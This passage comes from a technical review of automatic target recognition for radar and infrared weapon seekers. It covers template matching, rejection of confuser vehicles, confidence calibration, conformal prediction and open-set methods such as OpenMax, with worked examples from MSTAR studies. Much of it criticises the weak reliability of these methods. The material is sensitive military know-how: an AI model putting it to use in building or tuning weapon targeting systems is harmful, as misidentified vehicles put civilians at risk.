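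That figure covers only background clutter, because the test did not include the two confuser vehicles. The same fast matcher that removed 27 of the 30 clutter objects had accepted 121 of the 390 confuser images. Trees and buildings are much easier to tell from a tank than other vehicles are, so a low false alarm rate over empty country is poor evidence of how well the matcher would work on roads with traffic. Bray and Erteza (2021), in *Next-Gen SAR ATR*, describe an older template system from Sandia National Laboratories with the opposite weakness. It told vehicles apart reasonably well, but its clutter rejection was "not good enough", and its successor has a separate stage to remove clutter.

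### Matchers built from many images

Later matchers were designed to tolerate variation in a target without loosening the limit for everything else. A correlation filter combines training images from a range of viewing angles into a single reference pattern, so one filter can replace a group of templates. Correlating the pattern with a new image should produce a sharp peak for any view of the target within that range and low values otherwise.

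David Casasent's group at Carnegie Mellon University worked on such filters and related classifiers, and paid more attention to confusers than most of the field. Ramamoorthy and Casasent (2004), in *Classification and rejection of MSTAR data*, added two confusers to the two used in earlier studies and also tested clutter. Their classifier used the strength of an image's spatial frequencies, which stays the same when the vehicle is slightly off centre.

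Patnaik and Casasent (2005), in *MINACE filter classification algorithms for ATR using MSTAR data*, built sets of correlation filters for three target types and tested them on variants of the targets and two confusers. They used confuser and clutter images to choose each filter's setting, so the filters may reject the kinds of object used for tuning better than other kinds. Their follow-up with ten target types, *SAR classification and confuser and clutter rejection tests on MSTAR ten-class data* (2007), avoided this problem by using no confuser or clutter images in training or tuning. They reported that the method worked well on the larger set of types. Neither study gave the filters the direction the vehicle faced. Most earlier work had supplied that angle, although estimates of it from radar images can be far off.

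Zhao, Principe and colleagues compared standard template matching on MSTAR with trained classifiers, including a neural network and a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between types. The trained classifiers named the vehicles more accurately, and the team reported that these classifiers were significantly better at rejecting confusers.

### Templates made from simulated images

The Lincoln Laboratory matcher had real radar images of every vehicle type in its library, taken at the same site as the test images. *Multinomial Pattern Matching* (Richards, 2020) describes a Sandia matcher whose templates usually come from simulated images. The Sandia matcher sorts pixels into a few groups, for example four, by their relative rather than absolute brightness, which makes it less sensitive to a badly calibrated radar.

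Each template is built from about ten simulated images of one type seen from roughly one direction. For every pixel $k$ and brightness group $m$, the computer counts how many of the $N$ images have that pixel in that group, and estimates the probability

$$\hat p_{k,m}=\frac{\text{count}_{k,m}+\nu}{N+\nu M},$$

where $M$ is the number of groups and $\nu$ is a small constant that keeps any probability from being zero. With ten images, four groups and $\nu=1$, a pixel that falls in the brightest group in eight images has an estimated probability of 9/14, or 64%, of doing so again, while a group that never occurred gets 1/14, or 7%. Unlikely groups carry large penalties. To score a new image, the matcher looks up the penalty of each pixel and adds them up.

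The total is scaled so that images like the training images score around zero, with a standard deviation of one, and other objects score much higher. Images that score above a single limit are labelled "unknown". Unlike a closed-set network, which learns the differences between types, this method models each type separately.

Setting the limit still requires real data. Richards gives an example in which two templates share one limit. One accepts 95% of its own type and 40% of the confusers, and the other accepts 10% of its own type and 1% of the confusers. Engineers can shift and stretch each template's scores until the templates respond alike. They need sample images of the targets to set the share of targets accepted, and sample images of confusers to set the share of confusers accepted. The confuser rate holds only for confusers like the samples.

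In an experiment on the SAMPLE set, Richards trained templates for four vehicle types on simulated images and adjusted them with ten real images per type. The test used real images of those four types and of one vehicle outside the library, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun. The matcher rejected 90.8% of the anti-aircraft gun images. However, it assigned a type to only 51.6% of the images of known types, and 89.1% of those assignments were correct. The test also made the task easier by limiting the matcher's search to viewing directions within 20 degrees of the true one.

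The matcher left half of all targets unidentified, which would look like a failure by the standards of most image recognition. Richards says defence users usually accept a low detection rate to keep false alarms down. Even so, the matcher accepted about one in eleven images of the only confuser in the test.

### Putting confusers in the library

A plain matcher compares an image only with templates of the targets. Suppose the error limit is 25, as in the earlier example, and a delivery lorry has an error of 20 against target A. The error is within the limit, so the matcher labels the lorry A. If the library also holds templates of that lorry, and the error against them is 6, the matcher can reject the image because the lorry templates fit better. Engineers call these non-target templates confuser models.

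In-library confusers have their own templates, and out-of-library confusers do not. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, make the same division for neural networks, which they train to respond weakly to in-library confusers. Out-of-library confusers are the real test, because nobody can make templates of every vehicle on a road.

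Confuser models can also help reject vehicles that are not in the library, though less reliably. A different lorry might have an error of 22 against target A and 15 against the stored lorry, and the matcher would rightly reject it. But the matcher would still accept a bulldozer as A if its errors were 21 against target A and 30 against the stored lorry.

Zelnio, Ross and Bryant (2005), in *A demonstration of the confuser and likelihood modeling benefits for target detection*, tested a matcher based on mean squared error on the public MSTAR images. Adding confuser models raised the AUROC from 88% to 94%. Zelnio et al. also modelled how match scores are distributed for targets and for confusers. In tests with out-of-library confusers, the two additions together raised target detection from 0.40 to 0.65 at a false alarm rate of 0.1, and lowered the false alarm rate from 0.50 to 0.35 at a detection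 rate of 0.9.

The improvement is large, but the error rate is still high. In the earlier example of an area with 20 targets and 1,000 other vehicles, a false alarm rate of 0.1 gives 100 wrong acceptances both before and after the improvement. Correct acceptances rise from 8 to 13, so the share of acceptances that are wrong falls only from 93% to 88%.

Modelling the scores also lets a matcher state a confidence. If $s$ is the match score and $\pi$ the share of targets among the vehicles it meets, Bayes' rule gives

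$$P(\text{target}\mid s)=\frac{\pi\,p(s\mid\text{target})}{\pi\,p(s\mid\text{target})+(1-\pi)\,p(s\mid\text{confuser})}.$$

Zelnio and colleagues reported that the typical error in the matcher's confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.09. But the formula requires a value for $\pi$, the proportion of vehicles that are targets. A score that is eight times as common among targets as among confusers means an 89% chance of a target if half the vehicles are targets, but only about 14% if there are 20 targets among 1,020 vehicles. Bray and Erteza list the need to know the ratio of targets to confusers as a limitation of the older Sandia system, which could not calculate its confidence correctly without it.

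### How far the results reach

Template matching performed too differently across the trials to give a typical result. The next table shows the share of known and unknown vehicles each matcher accepted. A known vehicle counts as accepted even if the matcher misidentified it.

| Trial | Known vehicles accepted | Unknown vehicles accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novak and colleagues, 0.3 m | 96% | 12% |
| Novak and colleagues, 1.0 m | 95% | 61% |
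| Richards, simulated templates | 52% | 9% |
| Zelnio and colleagues, targets only | 40% | 10% |
| Zelnio and colleagues, with confuser and score models | 65% | 10% |

In the rows where the matcher accepted about a tenth of the unknown vehicles, it accepted 40% to 96% of the known ones. The matchers, vehicles and template sources differ between rows, so the table is not a ranking of the methods. For the same reason, none of these figures can be applied to a different seeker, even one that also uses radar templates.

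The trials also tested few unfamiliar vehicles. The 499 confuser images at Lincoln Laboratory show two individual vehicles from many directions, and the results for the two were very different. Richards tested one unknown type. A third confuser at Lincoln Laboratory could have moved the average a long way in either direction, depending on whether it looked more like the HMMWV or the M35.

All eighteen vehicles in the Lincoln Laboratory trial stood at the same site, so the trial did not test the matcher in new surroundings. Shaya recounts that Schumacher and colleagues raised this concern about MSTAR in 2004 and 2005. They showed that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting ground that the training and test images shared, and they warned against extrapolating from MSTAR to real conditions.

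Seekers that measure something else will have different confusers. One that identifies tanks mostly by shape and height, as Boulanin and Verbruggen describe, might easily tell a low utility vehicle from a tank but accept a bulldozer of the right size. An infrared seeker has to distinguish objects that give off similar heat. In *Minace filter tests on the Comanche IR database*, Casasent and Patnaik (2007) tested their correlation filters on infrared images and reported good rejection of confusers and clutter, again without training on either. They also found that the sharpness of the correlation peak was a better test than its height, so the choice of score affects which objects pass even with the same kind of filter.

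## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy in radar and infrared tests

An image analyst or a weapon's control software may act on the confidence a classifier reports. Researchers have studied whether stated probabilities match outcomes for about 75 years, according to Lane's *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), and one of the earliest measures came from weather forecasting. Radar target recognition took up the question late, and in 2003 Sandia researchers wrote in *An informative confidence metric for ATR* that the field had generally overlooked or ignored the need for a clear confidence measure.

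### Measuring the gap

Testing calibration requires many answers at the same confidence, but a network rarely outputs the same confidence twice. Evaluators therefore group answers with similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence.

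The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With $N$ answers in total and $n_b$ of them in bin $b$,

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{accuracy}_b-\mathrm{confidence}_b\,\bigr|.$$

Suppose a classifier gives 100 answers that fall into three bins.

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 60% | 11 | 55% | 0.05 |
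| 70–90% | 30 | 80% | 21 | 70% | 0.10 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 98% | 43 | 86% | 0.12 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.10, so the stated confidence differs from the accuracy by ten percentage points on average. The maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, is 0.12.

The ECE has several weaknesses. Overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin can cancel out. If a bin at 80% confidence holds 15 tanks, all named correctly, and 15 lorries, nine of them named correctly, its accuracy is 80% and its gap is zero, although only 60% of the lorries are named correctly. The result also depends on the bins, because a tiny change in one confidence can move an answer into the next bin and make the ECE jump. Some researchers prefer bins with equal numbers of answers, and *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes that version as more resilient. Small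 samples add noise, so with only 20 answers, a gap of 0.05 like the one in the first row could easily be chance. The ECE also has no sign, so a system that understates its accuracy by ten points gets the same 0.10 as one that overstates it by ten.

Most studies check only the probability of the type the classifier chooses. Lane warns that this may not be enough where an unlikely outcome has severe consequences. If a classifier gives 95% to a tank and 5% to an ambulance, the 5% may matter a great deal to the decision, but the usual ECE does not measure its calibration.

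### Correcting confidence after training

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that modern neural networks are poorly calibrated and that a simple correction, temperature scaling, can repair them adequately, as *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) recounts. The method divides every score by one number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

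A temperature $T$ above 1 narrows the gaps between scores and lowers the confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The order of the scores stays the same, so the predicted type does not change. Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the correct types the highest probability overall on a validation set, which consists of labelled images that the network did not train on. The best value is usually above 1 because networks are commonly overconfident, according to *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024).

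The unfamiliar chip in the earlier example had scores of −10, −13 and −15, and softmax gave type A 95%. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 4 gives −2.5, −3.25 and −3.75. Relative to the best score, the exponentials are 1, $e^{-0.75}\approx0.47$ and $e^{-1.25}\approx0.29$, which add up to about 1.76. Type A now gets 57%, type B 27% and type C 16%, and the classifier still returns A. The near-perfect match for type A also drops from 95% to 57%, so temperature scaling does not help reject the unfamiliar chip.

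A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts a value for a new case from similar known cases and estimates the prediction's uncertainty, so it can correct the network's confidence by different amounts for different images. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, apply it to the residual, which is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the confidence. If the network gave 90% confidence to a group of similar images but was right on only 70% of them, their average residual is −0.20, and the confidence for a new, similar image drops from 90% to about 70%. In the usual version, similarity depends on both the network's internal features and its confidence. An image whose features resemble none of the examples gets a correction based on its confidence alone, with a larger estimated uncertainty.

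### Averaging several networks

Another approach changes the classifier itself. A deep ensemble averages the outputs of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. If one network gives type A a 99% probability and another gives it 5%, the average is 52%, so disagreement lowers the confidence. Flynn and colleagues trained 25 copies of a network on mostly simulated radar images and averaged their raw scores before softmax. They judged the ensemble by accuracy and by AUROC for confusers, neither of which measures calibration.

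A Bayesian neural network stores a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value. To classify an image, it draws several sets of weights, runs the image through each and averages the results. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024) applied such a network to MSTAR to defend against deliberately manipulated images. It measures disagreement between the runs by their mutual information, which is the uncertainty of the averaged answer minus the average uncertainty of the single answers. For example, if there are two target types and two runs both give 50% to each type, the mutual information is zero, which points to an ambiguous image. If one run gives 90% to the first type and the other gives 90% to the second, the average is again 50%, but the mutual information is 0.53 bits because the two sets of weights disagree about what the image shows.

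Monte Carlo dropout is an approximation that needs less computation and randomly switches off parts of a single network on each run. Earlier research reviewed in *DUDES* (2023) found that its uncertainties are not calibrated and that deep ensembles do better. All of these methods need several runs per image, which can be too slow for a moving sensor.

### Radar tests in familiar and new scenes

A radar test from the car industry separates familiar from unfamiliar conditions. For *Investigation of Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra*, Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2021) mounted a radar on a car's front bumper and drove past seven kinds of object: cars, construction barriers, motorbikes, baby carriages, bicycles, pedestrians and stop signs. They recorded two scenes. The second had a different layout and different driving patterns, and some of the objects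 were different models or people.

The team trained ten networks on 192,186 samples from the first scene and fitted the confidence corrections on another 2,446 from that scene. The corrections were temperature scaling, a Gaussian process that works on the network's output probabilities, and a binning method that replaces each confidence with one of a few fixed values. They tested on 22,954 samples from a separate drive through the first scene and 33,895 from the second. Accuracy was 81.7% in the first scene and 59.4% in the second, and the corrections barely changed it.

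| Correction | ECE, first scene | ECE, new scene | Average confidence of wrong answers, first scene | Average confidence of wrong answers, new scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.117 | 0.307 | 82% | 85% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.064 | 0.224 | 70% | 74% |
| Binning | 0.011 | 0.155 | 61% | 66% |
| Gaussian process | 0.019 | 0.134 | 59% | 62% |

Without a correction, wrong answers had an average confidence above 80% in both scenes. The Gaussian process removed 84% of the calibration error in the first scene but only 56% in the new one, leaving an error of 0.134, which is more than the uncorrected network's error in the first scene. Calibration did not hold when the scene changed, although every correction still helped. The Gaussian process took about 35 microseconds per sample, against less than one for the other two corrections, and Patel and colleagues considered it too slow for real-time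 use.

They also distorted the radar spectra at three levels of severity. Average accuracy fell to 76%, 51% and 37%, but the network's confidence did not fall with it, and the ECE rose at each step. In a last test, the network classified five kinds of object that were not in its training data, including sandbags and concrete blocks, with very high confidence. The Gaussian process lowered that confidence significantly.

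These errors matter for monitoring a system in the field, where nobody labels the objects. One simple method uses average confidence to estimate accuracy. According to *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), detectors tend to become overconfident when radar echoes differ from the training data, which makes such estimates less accurate. If the uncorrected network tested by Patel and colleagues was overconfident in every bin, as their reliability diagrams suggest, its average confidence was about 93% in the first scene and 90% in the new one. Accuracy fell by 22 points, but a monitor based only on average confidence would have shown a drop of about three.

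### Calibration on MSTAR

Lee and Kim (2025) used radar data, training three types of network on 3,671 MSTAR images and testing them on 3,502 images taken at other depression angles. The Gaussian-process column in the next table gives results for their own version, which combines features from all layers and averages them within each layer.

| Network | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | ECE, no correction | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, Gaussian process |
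|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 100% | 97.9% | 0.011 | 0.021 | 0.008 |
| ResNet-18, a deeper standard network | 99.3% | 92.8% | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.032 |
| AConvNet, a network without fully connected layers | 98.6% | 76.4% | 0.183 | 0.169 | 0.085 |

Temperature scaling doubled the first network's calibration error. The network had classified every validation image correctly, so raising its confidence always improved the fit, and the temperature fell to 0.03. At that temperature, a target type that scores 0.1 points above the only other type gets a confidence of about 96%, compared with 52% without scaling. For ResNet-18, the fitted temperature was 1.005, which changes almost nothing. In both cases, the validation images were too easy to show how the network would behave on the test images.

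AConvNet shows the same problem more severely. Its test accuracy dropped from 93.3% to 76.4% in the last round of training, while its validation accuracy stayed near 99%. The validation results alone gave no reason to expect an ECE of 0.183. The Gaussian process reduced the ECE to 0.085, which is still about eight times that of the uncorrected small network.

The gains also depended on settings. When Lee and Kim used the maximum feature at each point instead of the average, their method raised the small network's ECE from 0.011 without correction to 0.014, and got AConvNet's ECE no lower than 0.122. They note that identifying the best layer for a single-layer Gaussian process requires the labels of the test images. Identifying whether averages or maxima work better also requires those labels.

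A low average calibration error can also hide a large error in one confidence bin. The small network had an ECE of 0.011 but a maximum calibration error of 0.66, so confidence and accuracy differed by 66 percentage points in one bin. That bin must have held few answers, or the ECE would have been higher. The same study found that two older corrections, isotonic regression and a Bayesian binning method, gave little or no benefit on MSTAR. With a tenth of the images, changing one setting of the binning method lowered its ECE from 0.300 to 0.062.

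Lee and Kim also tested simulated telescope data in which some classes appeared only at test time. Accuracy was 30%, and their method reduced the ECE from 0.268 to 0.165. The largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin remained close to 1, which they attribute partly to the unknown classes.

Two other studies try to cover known and unknown vehicles together. Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio (2024), in *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, calibrated radar classifiers on closed-set and open-set problems with only a small amount of measured data. *Unified Calibration-Based Failure Prediction Quantization for Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) adds artificial classes during training and guides decisions with an "identifiability" score for each image, based on similarity and dissimilarity. The method outperformed others on two widely used image sets, both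 in open-set recognition and in assessing reliability. Such a score can rank answers well without being a probability. If every right answer scores 0.6 and every wrong one 0.5, a threshold between them separates the two perfectly, even though answers scoring 0.6 are right 100% of the time, not 60%.

### Thermal images of people

Recent calibration work on infrared concerns detecting people. Unlike a classifier given a ready-made chip, a detector must also draw a box around each person, so measuring its accuracy requires a rule for how closely that box must match the true one. The usual rule divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together, and counts the box as correct if the result is at least 0.5.

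*Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) uses thermal images from drones to study the rule that a detection is correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough. A typical person in these images measures 12 by 19 pixels, and some measure only 4 by 12. A box that is off by two pixels sideways and one pixel vertically has an overlap score (intersection over union) of 0.87 on a target of 32 by 96 pixels but 0.30 on one of 4 by 12, so the detection of the smaller target counts as wrong although the box is almost on the person.

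Zhang and Su trained a detector with an extra objective that raises confidence for detections that count as correct under the rule and lowers it for the rest. They sorted the images into three groups by how clearly people stood out from their surroundings, and the extra objective increased calibration error in all three: from 0.069 to 0.076 where people stood out least, from 0.065 to 0.073 in the middle group, and from 0.065 to 0.068 where they stood out most. They then replaced the rule with one based on distance in pixels, which gives the shifted box 0.87 at either size. This lowered the error in all three groups compared with the first objective, and a final isotonic correction reduced it further.

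Zhang and Su measured that improvement with an error metric that uses the same distance rule, which favours the new objective, although a separate check on the distance between box centres also supported the improvement. Two studies can therefore report different calibration errors for the same detector if they define a correct answer differently. Published figures are comparable only if the definitions match.

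Surroundings also affect thermal confidence. In *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave a person detector the measured temperature difference between each candidate and its surroundings. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.142 with real differences correctly matched to candidates, and about 0.05 when the team either removed the absolute temperature scale or shuffled the differences. Temperature scaling largely removed the error that came from the scale, but not the error that came from matching each person with the real background.

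Zhang and Su suggest that a detector may learn to rely on the background as well as the person, because warm pavement and vehicles can look like a person at low resolution. When they moved images of people onto other backgrounds, the detector's confidence changed. A confidence correction fitted on one kind of ground may therefore be wrong on another.

### Prediction sets and their assumption

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible types and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) names split conformal prediction as one of the most common versions. To reach 90%, an engineer can proceed as follows:

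1. Take labelled images that the network did not train on, for example 99, and record one minus the probability that the network gave to each correct type.
2. Sort these 99 numbers and take the 90th smallest as the limit $q$.
3. For a new image, return every type whose probability is at least $1-q$.

If $q$ is 0.80, the set includes every type with a probability of at least 20%. The unfamiliar chip, with probabilities of 57%, 27% and 16% after temperature scaling, would get the set {A, B}. The 90% coverage is an average over all images, and it holds even for a poor network, because such a network gets a larger $q$ and larger sets.

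The guarantee assumes that the new images and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same source in no particular order. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* calls violations "all too common", and the new scene in the test by Patel and colleagues is one example. Unknown types also violate the assumption. No prediction set can contain a type that is missing from the list, so unknown types lower coverage as well as accuracy.

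One way to correct conformal prediction for new conditions is to give more weight to the calibration images that resemble them. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that this works if the images change but the probability that a given image shows each target type stays the same. It also requires enough images from the new conditions to estimate the weights. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) instead recalibrated with unlabelled images from the new conditions, using the network's own answers as labels. This reduced the loss of coverage on standard image datasets but made the prediction sets larger, and a set that includes both a tank and a lorry can contain the right answer without justifying an attack.

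Even when a method meets its average target, its misses can be concentrated in the hardest cases. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) tested a mix of 90% ordinary photographs and 10% corrupted ones. The standard method kept its 90% average coverage but fell short on the images where the network was least reliable. For a seeker, those could be unusual views and partly hidden vehicles.

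The method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) reaches the chosen coverage over long periods without any assumption about how the data change. It enlarges its prediction sets after a miss and shrinks them slightly after a success, so it needs the true type of each object soon after classifying it. A traffic camera or factory inspection system might get that feedback, but a missile that makes one identification per flight does not.

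## Rejecting unknown types with an already trained radar classifier

Engineers can add an "unknown" answer to a trained classifier without changing its weights by using a post-hoc detector. For each new image, the detector computes a score from the network's outputs or internal features and compares it with a rejection threshold. Post-hoc detectors need little extra computation, and *MahaVar* (2026), which proposes one, notes that changing the model is often infeasible in real deployments. However, the network learned its features from known types only, and a post-hoc detector cannot supply features the network never learned. *BootOOD* (2025) reports that these methods often stop improving when the unknown objects resemble the known ones.

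### Thresholds on the output scores

The simplest detectors use only the network's final scores $z_1,\dots,z_K$ and the softmax probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ computed from them:

$$S_{\text{soft}}=\max_i p_i,\qquad S_{\text{raw}}=\max_i z_i.$$

*SABRE* (2026) traces the threshold on the softmax probability to a 2017 paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel. A related detector uses the energy score, and *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives its formula. With the sign reversed and the temperature set to 1, the energy score is $\log\sum_i e^{z_i}$, which lies between the largest raw score and that score plus $\log K$. For the unfamiliar chip with raw scores of −10, −13 and −15, it is about −9.9, so it keeps the scores' overall level, which softmax discards.

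An engineer can set the rejection threshold without any images of unknown types. Given 200 images of known types that the network did not train on, the engineer can sort their scores and place the threshold at the eleventh lowest, which accepts 190 of them, or 95%. The false acceptance rate then depends entirely on which unknown vehicles the radar encounters.

*Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) compares a raw-score threshold with OpenMax, a more elaborate method explained below. The networks were trained on seven MSTAR types, with the BMP2, BTR70 and T72 as the unknowns. Overall accuracy, which counts known vehicles named correctly and unknown vehicles rejected, was 86.7% for the raw-score threshold and 73.7% for OpenMax. The paper lists 1,838 test images of known vehicles and 587 of unknown ones. On that mix, a closed-set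 classifier that named every known vehicle correctly and rejected nothing would score 75.8%, which is higher than OpenMax's score.

This split is hard because the withheld BTR70 and T72 are close relatives of the BTR60 and T62, which the networks were trained on. A plot of an unmodified network's features shows the unknown vehicles overlapping with the BTR60 and the 2S1 howitzer. The experiment was run three times, but the paper doesn't report the spread between runs.

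How well a softmax threshold works depends just as heavily on which types are unknown. Before their calibration study, Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, trained a network on five MSTAR types and plotted its largest softmax probability for images of all ten. The known and unknown vehicles separated fairly well. When they trained on the other five types instead, the boundary became much less distinct. Both plots overstate how well the method works, because Lee and Kim chose the threshold that worked best on the test images, including those of unknown vehicles. They also trained with softened labels to reduce overconfidence, giving the correct type 68% and each of the other four 8%, so a network trained with ordinary labels might behave differently.

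### How OpenMax adds an unknown class

OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced in 2015, checks whether an image's scores look like those of the type it supposedly belongs to. The preparation uses only known types:

1. For each type $j$, collect the score vectors of training images that the network classified correctly, and average them into a class mean $m_j$.
2. Measure the distance of each of these vectors from $m_j$, and keep only the largest distances, known as the tail.
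3. Fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the tail.

The fitted curve converts any distance $d$ greater than $\tau_j$ into a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how extreme it is for type $j$:

$$F_j(d)=1-\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{d-\tau_j}{\lambda_j}\right)^{\kappa_j}\right].$$

For smaller distances, $F_j$ is zero. With $\tau=10$, $\lambda=5$ and $\kappa=2$, a distance of 12 gives 0.15 and a distance of 20 gives 0.98.

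For a new image, OpenMax ranks the types by score, with rank $r_j=1$ for the highest, and revises the top $\alpha$ of them:

$$\omega_j=1-\frac{\alpha-r_j+1}{\alpha}\,F_j(d_j),\qquad \hat z_j=\omega_j z_j,\qquad \hat z_{\text{unknown}}=\sum_j(1-\omega_j)\,z_j.$$

Types ranked below the top $\alpha$ keep $\omega_j=1$. The score removed from each type goes to a new unknown class, and softmax then runs over all $K+1$ classes. The system rejects the image if the unknown class has the highest probability or if the winning probability is below a threshold.

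Giusti, Ghio and colleagues (2022) report intermediate values for two images in *Proportional Similarity-Based Openmax Classifier for Open Set Recognition in SAR Images*. Their network classifies eight vehicle types. The first image is 5.53 from the BTR70's class mean, which is close enough that $F$ is zero, so its BTR70 score stays at 22.38. The M2's score drops from 13.92 to 1.74, and the unknown class gets a score of 14.24. OpenMax assigns BTR70 a probability of more than 99%.

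The second image scores 20.95 for the M2 and 16.17 for the BTR70, so softmax would give the M2 99% confidence. But the image is about 20 from both class means, and $F$ is about 0.99 for each. OpenMax lowers the M2's score to 0.01 and the BTR70's to 2.12 and gives the unknown class 39.94, so it rejects the image.

### Where OpenMax goes wrong on radar images

Giusti's group first tried OpenMax on radar images in 2022, using the SAMPLE dataset. The group knew of no earlier test on SAR or on inverse SAR, which builds an image from the motion of the object instead of the sensor. *Open set recognition in SAR images using the Openmax approach* analyses two errors, rejecting a known vehicle and accepting an unknown one, and traces both to how OpenMax scores the unknown class.

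OpenMax can accept an unknown vehicle as a known type when the network produces negative scores. Suppose an image lies far from every class mean, so $F$ is 1 for every class, and its scores for three types are 5, −8 and −10. With $\alpha=3$, the revised scores are 0, −2.7 and −6.7. The negative scores reduce the unknown class's score to $5-5.3-3.3=-3.7$, so the system assigns the image to the leading type with about 91% probability. With $\alpha=1$, OpenMax would revise only the leading score. The unknown class would then receive a score of 5 and a probability of 99%, and the system would reject the image.

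OpenMax can reject a known vehicle as unknown when the network produces only positive scores. For example, an image may fit its own type perfectly but be far from the other seven, with scores of 12 for the right type and 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 for the rest. With $\alpha=8$, the unknown class collects 24.5 from the seven wrong types, more than the correct type's 12. A smaller $\alpha$ would avoid this, but Giusti and colleagues point out that choosing $\alpha$ well requires knowledge about the unknown images that an engineer would not have. Engineers must also choose the tail size. For photographs, *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) tuned OpenMax's settings with a grid search.

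Oveis, Giusti and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Openmax approach for the classification of radar images*, changed the method so that it doesn't rely on prior knowledge of the unknowns, and tested it on MSTAR. The proportional-similarity version from Giusti and colleagues removes negative scores by subtracting the lowest score from all of them, and uses the full range of distances instead of the tail. It also compares the image's similarity to each type with the similarity between the types themselves. A moderately high M2 score therefore doesn't count against a BTR70 image if BTR70s in the training set usually score that way.

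Giusti and colleagues trained on 630 images of eight types, withheld the 2S1 and BMP2, and tested on 538 images, 104 of them of unknown types. Two withheld types in a single split are weak evidence for claims about unknown vehicles in general. A peer reviewer asked them to explain how the method separates known from unknown types and, if it uses a threshold, why they chose it.

Neither revision changes the network's features, and *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) notes that the original method does not either. Any version will therefore accept an unknown vehicle as a known type if its scores fall near that type's mean.

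### OpenMax results on MSTAR and on range profiles

*An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) used OpenMax as a baseline in a harder test, with only three known MSTAR types (the BMP2, BTR70 and T72) and the other seven treated as unknown. OpenMax had a true-positive rate of 74.9% on known vehicles and falsely accepted 20.7% of unknown ones. In the earlier example of an area with 20 targets and 1,000 other vehicles, these rates would give about 15 correct acceptances and 207 false ones. Wang and colleagues set the OpenMax threshold to 0.20 and gave each competing method its own value, from 0.0001 to 0.50, without explaining the choices. Different thresholds could have changed the comparison.

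The most recent test uses range profiles instead of images. A range profile records echo strength against distance along the radar's line of sight, so it is one-dimensional and quicker to collect than a SAR image. In *JointHRRP-Net*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated profiles of twelve aircraft types under several kinds of jamming and trained a network that separates the target's echo from the jamming. They then applied OpenMax to the network's features, treating nine types as known and three as unknown. They fitted the Weibull curves to validation profiles that the network had classified correctly, revised the top three scores and set the threshold at 0.5.

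The network correctly identified 96.3% of known aircraft and accepted 99.75% of them as known, with an AUROC of 90.5%. The results don't include the false acceptance rate at the chosen threshold. If the scores of known and unknown aircraft follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC and acceptance rate imply that about 83% of the unknown profiles also pass. The real distributions may differ, but a threshold that rejects only one in 400 known aircraft is almost certainly loose. Zhao and colleagues also used a single fixed split that took the types in order, so the result may depend on which three aircraft came last.

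### Distance and density in the network's features

Other detectors use features from a layer before the final scores, because these features contain more information about the image than the scores do. Let $h(x)$ be the feature vector of image $x$.

The Mahalanobis detector assumes that the features of each known type form a bell-shaped cloud. It computes a mean $\mu_c$ for each type $c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all types, which describes how widely the features vary and how they vary together. The score is the distance to the nearest type:

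$$D^2(x)=\min_c\,\bigl(h(x)-\mu_c\bigr)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(h(x)-\mu_c\bigr).$$

Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. If an image is 5 away from the mean in both, the first feature adds 25 to its squared Mahalanobis distance and the second adds 0.25, because a deviation of 5 is unusual only for the first.

A k-nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the cloud's shape. It stores the feature vectors of the training images and measures the distance from the new image's vector to the $k$-th closest stored vector. This is close to template matching, except that it compares learned features instead of pixels.

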